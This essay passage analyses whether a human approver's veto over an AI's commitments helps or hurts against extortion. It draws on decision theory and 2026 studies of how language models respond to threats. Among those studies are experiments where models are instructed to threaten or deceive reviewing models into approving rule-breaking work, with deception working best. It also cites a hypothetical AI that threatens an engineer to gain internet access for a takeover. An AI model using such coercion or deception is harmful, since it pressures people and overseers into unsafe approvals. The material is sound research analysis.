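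An informal check from early 2026 gives a more detailed picture. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes putting several puzzles to seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box. The author then cut the prize in the opaque box from $1 million to $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the evidential calculation now favours two boxes:

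- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok calculated roughly the same expected values as DeepSeek but still took one box. In the smoking lesion problem, every model that answered chose to smoke, contrary to the standard form of evidential decision theory. Their answers fit functional decision theory better, although under that theory one-boxing for $1,001 would make sense only if the predictor were right more than 99.95% of the time.

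If models reason about threats in the same way, they would probably refuse to pay the writer of the termite letter, and the director's veto would add little in that case. A model that takes one box by habit, regardless of the numbers, might keep refusing ransoms even when more than a tenth of threateners are unconditional and paying would be cheaper. Both points are guesses, because the check involved a few conversations with each model and no real stakes.

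Models can also be as sensitive to wording as people are. After the training in prisoner's dilemmas described earlier, researchers asked Kimi K2.6 whether cooperating with a copy of oneself is irrational. It answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none of 20 before the training. When they asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no all 20 times, before and after training. Mentioning the forum appears to have been enough to restore the model's earlier answer.

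The training did change Kimi's answers to other questions. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The researchers used an artificial set-up that made the effect easy to produce, and they think the pressure would probably be weaker in ordinary training. But a company can't check its AI's decision theory once and assume it will stay the same, because an update could unintentionally change how the model responds to predictors. Thieves who had tested the old version would then have an outdated forecast.

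These tests record what models recommend or say they would do, so they can't establish that a model would keep a promise when doing so put it at a disadvantage. They also don't involve an approver, so they don't show whether a model would describe its reasoning fairly to someone who disagreed with it.

### Models under threat

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had language models play both roles in the ultimatum game, with different sums of money and with opponents described as human or AI. The models differed from one another, but their behaviour was predictable once the researchers accounted for the stakes and the type of opponent. An outsider who wants to predict a joint human-AI system may therefore be able to learn how its model responds to unfair offers by making it offers of different sizes, without stealing its weights.

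*Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* describes a test of how readily models coerce others. A model needs a piece of work from another AI worker, Atlas, who always politely declines. The model can report failure or keep writing to Atlas, and it isn't told to make threats. The researchers record how much pressure it applies on a nine-level scale. Because Atlas always refuses, the test doesn't show whether coercion works.

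Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether one model could get another to approve something that broke the rules, such as a product feature that violated privacy law or code with a security flaw. The reviewing model had the written rules and could refuse. In some runs, the researchers told the first model to argue, deceive or threaten. Some of its threats targeted the reviewing model and others targeted a named person.

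| Instruction to the first model | Increase in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Threaten | 6 |
| Argue | 19 |
| Deceive | 31 |

The effect of threats was also uneven, with none in the privacy reviews. Some models refused to make threats, which lowers the average. But even among runs where the instruction led the model to attempt a threat, Smith and colleagues estimate an effect of only about 6 points, after allowing for biases in the comparison. Part of that increase may come from persistence, because a reviewer who said no to a threatening model had to hear more from it, while runs without threats ended at the first decision.

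When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80% of the time and said 77% of the time that it did not affect their assessment. They held to this even when refusing put the named person at risk. In 13% of its rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that approving under coercion would itself be a failure. This is close to the fixed rule against exploitation that Kokotajlo suggested for AIs.

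The approvals are harder to interpret. No reviewer that mentioned the threats gave them as its reason for approving. Reviewers may have found the accompanying arguments convincing, or they may have used the arguments as a face-saving way to back down, which people sometimes need when they concede to a threat. In both cases, whoever made the threat gets what they demanded.

Threats worked much better when two models negotiated over the time of a meeting. A model told to threaten got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it wasn't told to use undue influence. Another 44.7% of runs ended without agreement, mostly when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the threatening model rejected. The target in these negotiations had no policy document listing which requests to refuse. This may partly explain why it gave way more often, although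 the two settings also differed in other ways.

For a company choosing between a frightened director and an AI reviewer, these results favour the AI more for resisting open threats than for resisting lies. A thief might get an AI reviewer to release money more easily by disguising the ransom as an ordinary invoice than by threatening anyone. Smith and colleagues didn't test human reviewers on the same cases, so the comparison with the director is indirect. They also note that models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

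Their reviewers were responding to a threat that had already been made, and nobody had predicted their response when deciding whether to threaten them. The surrogate-goal experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues also began with a threat already made. A closer test of the veto would give a predictor access to both an AI and its human approver, let the AI propose a rule against paying, and vary whether the predictor had finished before the approver decided. Approvers who signed the rule before the prediction was complete but rejected it afterward would be reasoning as the finance director does.

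## Which error costs more under different threat models

### One habit behind two errors

When a demand or proposal reaches the finance director, she asks what her response will change. Paying the writer of the termite letter would change nothing about the warehouse, so she keeps the $1,000. Her response to a ransom demand determines whether the thieves destroy the company's records, so she wants to pay. Because she reasons this way, she stops the AI from paying for good news, but she also makes the company worth threatening and rejects the rule against ransoms once the thieves have finished their tests.

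Yudkowsky and Soares trace the habit to how a causal agent imagines acting differently. He imagines changing only his act and its effects. Suppose he has termites, gets the letter and refuses to pay. If asked what would have happened had he paid, he says the letter would still have come and the house would still have had termites. That would mean a predictor who is never wrong had made a mistake, but the assumption does him no harm because the letter has no effect on the termites. The director makes a similar assumption when she imagines that the ransom demand would have come even if she were known to refuse. Her assumption harms the company, because thieves who could predict a refusal would have left it alone.

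One prompt that Oesterheld and colleagues used in their surrogate-goal experiments told a model never to give in to silly or non-credible threats and always to give in to highly effective ones. One silly threat was a protester's warning that he would stop watering his houseplants unless a manufacturer dropped a product. A director could follow these instructions perfectly and still be an ideal target, because they don't account for whether giving in to effective threats attracts more of them.

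A veto exposes the company to the director's errors instead of the AI's. Which errors are worse depends on the threat model, meaning who might exploit the company, what they can see and what they want.

### When extortion is worth attempting

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* judges how well extortion is likely to work by three ratios:

- The gain ratio is what the threatener gains if the target pays, divided by what it loses by carrying out the threat. It should be above 1.
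- The payment ratio is what the target loses by paying, divided by the extra loss if it refuses and the threat goes ahead. It should be below 1.
- The harm ratio is the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener. It should be above 1.

All three conditions have to hold, so a target can protect itself by changing any one of the ratios. The conditions are rules of thumb, but two of them give thresholds used earlier. If the gain ratio is *r*, demands become profitable once the target pays more than 1/(1 + *r*) of them, which is one third in the company's game. If the payment ratio is *s*, the target loses less by refusing every demand than by paying every demand as long as the share of unconditional threateners is below *s*/(1 + *s*), which is one tenth.

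| Version of the game | Gain ratio | Payment ratio | Harm ratio | Demands are profitable if the target pays more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2 | 0.11 | 20 | 33% |
| The thieves demand 90 instead of 10 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 5% |
| Carrying out the threat costs the thieves 50 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 | 83% |
| The company is certain to retaliate | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 71% |

A demand of 90 fails the payment condition, and *Heuristics* calls a demand that large unreasonable because it is nearly as bad as the threat. That may not protect the company, because the director would still be tempted to pay.

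The last row adapts an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, in which the target has a button of its own. Here the company can retaliate after an attack, which makes the thieves lose a further 20 and the company lose 10. If the thieves are certain it will retaliate, the company could pay seven demands in ten and still not be worth threatening. But once the records are gone, retaliating would lose the company another 10 without restoring them. A director who reasons causally would call it off if she could, and she might not let the AI promise it in the first place.

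### Criminals who threaten the approver

A criminal who threatens the director once, at her home, probably knows nothing about the AI, but he knows her job and that she can order a transfer. The ratios are even better for him than in the original game because she would pay with the company's money but suffer the harm herself, which puts her own payment ratio close to zero.

*Factors* describes a more exotic version. An AI that needs internet access to take over the world tells an engineer named Bob to connect it, and threatens to kill him later if he refuses and it takes over anyway. Bob has some reason to doubt the threat, since the AI would gain nothing by killing him after it had won. If he can destroy the AI, the threat fails, unless a later version of the same system could carry it out. *Factors* guesses that a superintelligence could make most people give in if they hadn't prepared.

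Conceding is the error to worry about here, and it is possible because the overseer can order payments. Her vetoes hardly matter, because the AI isn't asking for anything. It isn't clear that she reasons badly by paying, since refusing deters no one if the criminal didn't predict her response and nobody will hear about the outcome. The company made its mistake earlier, when it gave the power to move the money to one person who could be frightened into using it.

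A veto could also make obedience harder to verify. *Factors* points out that threats are less attractive if the target can pretend to give in. If the bank let the company cancel any transfer within 24 hours, the criminal couldn't be sure of getting the money when he left her house. But he might stay for the 24 hours, so it would be safer if she couldn't make the transfer at all.

A gang that keeps coming back sees less of the director but more of her record. Causal reasoning works better against it, because future demands are an effect of paying. As *Factors* notes, giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000 if it invites others. Suppose each payment of 10 leads to an average of *k* further demands of 10, from this gang or from others, and the company pays those too. As long as *k* is below 1, its expected total loss is

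10 / (1 − *k*)

The company loses a total of 20 if *k* is 0.5 and 100 if *k* is 0.9. At 1 or above, the loss grows without limit. If refusing costs 100 once and ends the demands, a causal director should pay when *k* is below 0.9 and refuse when it is higher. She may badly underestimate *k*, especially if she believes a promise of secrecy, but that is an ordinary factual mistake that the AI could correct with evidence.

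The powers to order and to forbid payments both matter against such a gang, because it learns from what the company pays. Forbidding a promise to refuse does less damage than usual, since a record of refusals can provide much of the same deterrence. But that record may not deter larger threats. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that when stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to behave honestly while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. A commenter replied that if good behaviour in small matters proved so little, fewer agents would bother with it, which would make it informative again. A gang that has watched the company refuse ten small demands might still reasonably try a large one.

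### A rival AI that can model the approver

A rival AI that can inspect the company's AI and predict the director can choose which of them to exploit. An evidential AI is vulnerable to messages like the termite letter. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a version that targets an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. The AI assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, an expected loss of $600,000. A researcher who has its source code sends it a message on the same terms as the termite letter, and an evidential AI pays him.

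Suppose the company's AI uses evidential decision theory but has bound itself never to pay ransoms. If every payment needs both its consent and the director's, both kinds of attack fail, because she blocks the payment for good news and the AI blocks the ransom. If the AI can pay without her, the rival sends it good news. If she can order payments without the AI, the rival sends her a ransom demand. Ordering payments is therefore her most dangerous power here. The power to forbid the AI's promise to refuse is nearly as dangerous, because without that promise the AI would want to pay the ransom too.

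Being easy to predict can help the company if the rival predicts a refusal. *Factors* relays an argument that the worse predictor in such a contest has the advantage, because the better predictor can verify the worse one's commitments. But if the director would overrule the refusal, the rival will predict that too. When both sides can predict each other perfectly, *Factors* finds no obvious winner. The target might deter the threat by being certain to refuse, but the threatener might just as plausibly commit to following through and make the target give in.

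*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) examines games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what another will do, and when this builds trust or backfires. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and Sauerberg consider a simulator that learns only the odds of each action. They prove that this doesn't lead to outcomes that are better for both players in any game where the simulated player's action can depend on the simulator's. The director is in that position, since she responds to whatever the rival offers or threatens, so the company shouldn't expect to get cooperation in return for revealing her odds. A rival could still profit from learning that she pays 40% of ransoms. Both sides can benefit in some other games, such as those where the simulator can choose how far to trust the other player.

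A director is less likely to block useful bargains with a rival like this than with a distant civilisation. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that causal agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's code. Each runs a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The rival responds to the program it reads, so the benefit is causal and the director has no objection. But if she can still stop the AI from cooperating afterwards, the rival has to trust her as well as the code.

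*Commitment and credibility* suggests another defence, which is for the company to refuse to look at a rival's proof that it will carry out a threat. Verifying a complicated commitment usually takes some help from the other side, and a target has little reason to help someone prove that a threat is real. A kidnapper can hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill his hostages. But a causal director would be tempted to look at the proof, because it would help her decide whether to pay. The defence is also weaker against crude automatic devices, which anyone can understand without help.

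### A distant agent that acts on predictions alone

An agent in another galaxy can't watch the company or contact its director, so it can only predict what the AI and the director will do together. The AI's errors matter most here, since it might give away a fortune in a trade nobody can check. The director's useful powers are to forbid payments and to forbid promises to make them. Her power to order payments does little damage because the distant agent can't frighten her into using it.

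Even a capable distant agent may have reasons not to make threats. *Factors* notes that an agent that reasons acausally may take its own decision to extort as evidence that others will extort it. An updateless agent might go further and reason that, before it knew its place in the world, it was as likely to be a victim as a threatener. Both arguments require the agent's decisions to be strongly linked to those of others, and an agent confident that nobody could threaten it might ignore the first argument.

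If such links are weak, the director also gives up less by blocking trades. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* argues that Newcomb-like problems are rarer in ordinary life than many people think. Nate Soares had suggested that people's faces reveal how trustworthy they are, so deciding to cheat someone is evidence that the victim already distrusts you. The post replies that a person who knows how trustworthy she is, and how she is thinking about her expression, learns nothing further from her decision. Defenders of evidential decision theory make the same point about the smoker who notices her craving. The post adds that two agents who endorse the same decision theory may still model a problem differently, so one's choice may be weak evidence of the other's.

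This is a reason to think that many acausal trades would be worth little, but it doesn't apply to exact copies. The thieves in the ransom case tested an exact copy and act on a finished prediction. They are close enough to send a real demand, so a director takes a much bigger risk by dismissing them than by dismissing a distant civilisation.

### An unconditional threatener

An unconditional threatener makes its threat whatever the company would do, so the ordinary causal calculation is correct here. Paying costs 10 and refusing costs 100, so a binding promise to refuse is the expensive error. If the AI has made that promise, the director's power to order payments saves the company 90, although the same power is harmful against a rival that can predict her. Her power to forbid payments costs the company 90 if she uses it against an AI that wants to pay.

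The critic of Kokotajlo's fixed defences pointed out that threateners can have the same reason to bind themselves as their targets do, so this behaviour isn't limited to madmen. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* adds that threateners may expect most targets to give in to a fixed demand. The post says smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but it gives the hypothetical example of a misaligned AI that is very confident its opponent will back down and doesn't much mind a fight if it is wrong.

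Ordinary thieves can fake such determination, so the director can't tell from the demand whether a thief is an unconditional threatener. An insurer that had handled hundreds of cases could estimate better than she could how common unconditional threateners are, and the company could use that estimate to set its policy before the next demand. If the estimate is well below one in ten, refusing is worth the occasional loss.

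### An AI that reasons badly with nobody watching

Some AIs would make terrible commitments without an adversary encouraging them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she follows evidential decision theory and believes that she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 would be strong evidence that a ray has hit her. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief, and she can go on losing $99 every time she faces the choice.

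If the company's AI asked to make a habit like this permanent, the director would see at once that choosing the $100 doesn't cause cosmic rays. But she would need a strict veto to stop the habit, because a lenient veto would allow it on the grounds that taking $1 is better than taking nothing.

Other faulty commitments have nothing to do with decision theory. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines AI agents that make promises they have no means of keeping, and measures whether a model can identify which abilities its set-up gives it. An AI with no memory between sessions might promise a customer that it will remember to check a cargo next month. An approver needs to know what the system can do to catch this error, so a finance director may not be the right person for the job.

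AI agents also have trouble negotiating contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests self-interested agents that can write their own agreements and finds that they perform poorly when the parties are in unequal positions. A shipping company that deals with small suppliers and giant ports would have unequal negotiations most of the time.

Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem*, tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks the reader to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been able to bind herself to anything she liked. An approver is most valuable when the AI, like that toddler, is prone to rash commitments. The powers to forbid promises and payments are useful in that case, while the power to order payments is unnecessary but harmless until a threatener appears.

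The approver could sometimes be an automatic check instead of a person. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), on bargaining in supply chains, argues that a delegated deal should be judged by whether the principal would have authorised it, and proposes auditing agents before they get the job. It also suggests that automatic checks on a deal's profit could act as credible commitments. A check that rejected every deal below a fixed profit would stop some foolish bargains, and threats wouldn't change its result. It would also reject a good commitment whose benefits never appear in the accounts, such as a surrogate goal.

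Nobody knows how often a capable AI would propose a ruinous commitment if left alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk has barely begun testing models' commitments, and it said in mid-2026 that very limited capacity was holding back its work on safe Pareto improvements.

### A rough balance

A simple formula can still show which unknowns matter most. The net value of giving someone a veto, together with the power to order payments that often comes with it, is roughly

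*bdB* − *uU* − *tL*

The first term is the benefit, where *b* is the chance that the AI proposes a harmful commitment, *d* is the share of these that the approver stops, and *B* is the harm one would cause. The second is the loss from excessive caution, where *u* is the chance that the approver blocks a useful commitment and *U* is its value. In the third, *t* is the chance that an occasion for a threat arises and *L* is the expected loss when one does.

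Suppose, for illustration, that *b* = 0.02, *d* = 0.8, *B* = 1,000, *u* = 0.1, *U* = 30 and *t* = 0.2. The veto then saves 16 by stopping harmful commitments and loses 3 by blocking useful ones, which leaves 13 before any threats. In the ransom game, *L* depends on how often the director pays. If she pays 20% of the time, *L* is 0, because thieves who can estimate this don't send demands. It is 64 if she pays 40% of the time and 10 if she always pays. After subtracting *tL*, the net value of the veto is 13, 0.2 or 11, respectively.

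| Figures | Pays 20% | Pays 40% | Pays 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = 1,000, *t* = 0.2 | 13 | 0.2 | 11 |
| *B* = 500, *t* = 0.2 | 5 | −7.8 | 3 |
| *B* = 10,000, *t* = 0.2 | 157 | 144.2 | 155 |
| *B* = 1,000, *t* = 0.02 | 13 | 11.7 | 12.8 |
| *B* = 1,000, *t* = 0.5 | 13 | −19 | 8 |

With the original figures, the veto does more harm than good only if the director pays about 33%–39% of demands. Raising the chance of an occasion for a threat to 0.5 widens that range to 33%–82%. An approver who wavers is therefore probably too risky for a famous, wealthy company, though acceptable for one that thieves seldom think about.

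The row with *B* at 10,000, where the veto looks safe whatever the director does, may be misleading because an AI that could sign away 10,000 probably controls assets that thieves could threaten to destroy. If the stakes in the ransom game were also ten times as large, the net value at 40% would be 29 instead of 144.2. Defending the veto with a small *b* and an enormous *B* also resembles the argument of Pascal's mugger, who can justify any demand by promising a large enough reward. Someone who imagines a terrible enough commitment can likewise justify any amount of caution.

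The loss *L* also needs a baseline. The figures above compare the company with one whose AI always refuses, so thieves who can predict the AI leave that company alone. The veto is worth more if the AI would have paid every demand itself, because the company would then have lost 10 on each occasion without the director. With *t* at 0.2, this adds 2 to every value in the first row, bringing them to 15, 2.2 and 13.

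With the original figures, the approver must also stop at least 15% of the AI's harmful commitments to make up for the useful ones she blocks. A director who approved proposals without reading them would stop almost none, but she would also block few useful ones.

The director can stop harmful commitments by forbidding promises and payments, but the third term comes mainly from her power to order payments. A company could withhold this one power and keep most of the 13, provided the AI refuses ransoms reliably. If the AI needs a binding promise to refuse and the director forbids that promise, the company becomes a target for extortion again.

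### Whether a veto is safer because it can be lifted

Someone who distrusts all these numbers might still favour a veto because a mistaken veto seems easier to correct. The director can approve a commitment next month that she rejected today, but nobody can release the AI from a permanent one. Kokotajlo's relief that he couldn't commit to being updateless illustrates the value of being able to reconsider.

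The argument works if the opportunity will still be there next month. Suppose a proposed commitment has a 98% chance of gaining 30 and a 2% chance of losing 1,000. Approving it now has an expected value of 29.4 − 20 = 9.4. If a month's study would reveal whether it would gain or lose, she could wait and approve it only if it would gain. The expected value of waiting is then 29.4 multiplied by the chance that the offer is still open, so waiting is better if that chance is above 32%. If the company also expected to lose 10 to thieves during the month, the chance would have to be above 66%.

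A bargain with a distant civilisation can presumably wait a month, but a ship drifting onto the rocks needs a tug right away. Bargaining may also have deadlines that nobody can see. Surrogate goals, for example, may work only if they are adopted before other commitments. DiGiovanni warns that humans in the loop, as well as AIs, could rule out safe Pareto improvements by mistake. A director who refused to decide might lose the best option while believing that she was keeping them all open.

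She can't reverse the effects of a threat either. If the thieves destroy the records because the company refused to pay, lifting the veto won't restore them. If she pays, the money is gone and the thieves have learned that she pays. The thieves' predictions can also outlast a change of policy. If they tested the company in March, they may act on what they found long after she approves a better rule in April.

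The ease of lifting a veto is also a weakness. If the director can lift it after careful study to correct an honest mistake, she can also lift it because someone has threatened her, and an extortionist can demand that she do so. A veto on payments deters thieves only to the extent that they think she won't lift it.

How important it is to be able to reverse a commitment depends on what the commitment would make the AI do. If a promise to refuse ransoms is a mistake, the company loses whatever the threatener destroys each time the AI refuses. A mistaken promise to retaliate can start a fight that nobody wanted. *Commitment and credibility* describes Soviet nuclear control systems that sensors alone could trigger, so that retaliation would need almost no human involvement. It also notes that unforeseen details such as odd weather have brought nuclear powers close to launching by mistake. A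 person who can call off an attack makes the deterrent less credible, but may be the only protection left if there is a false alarm.
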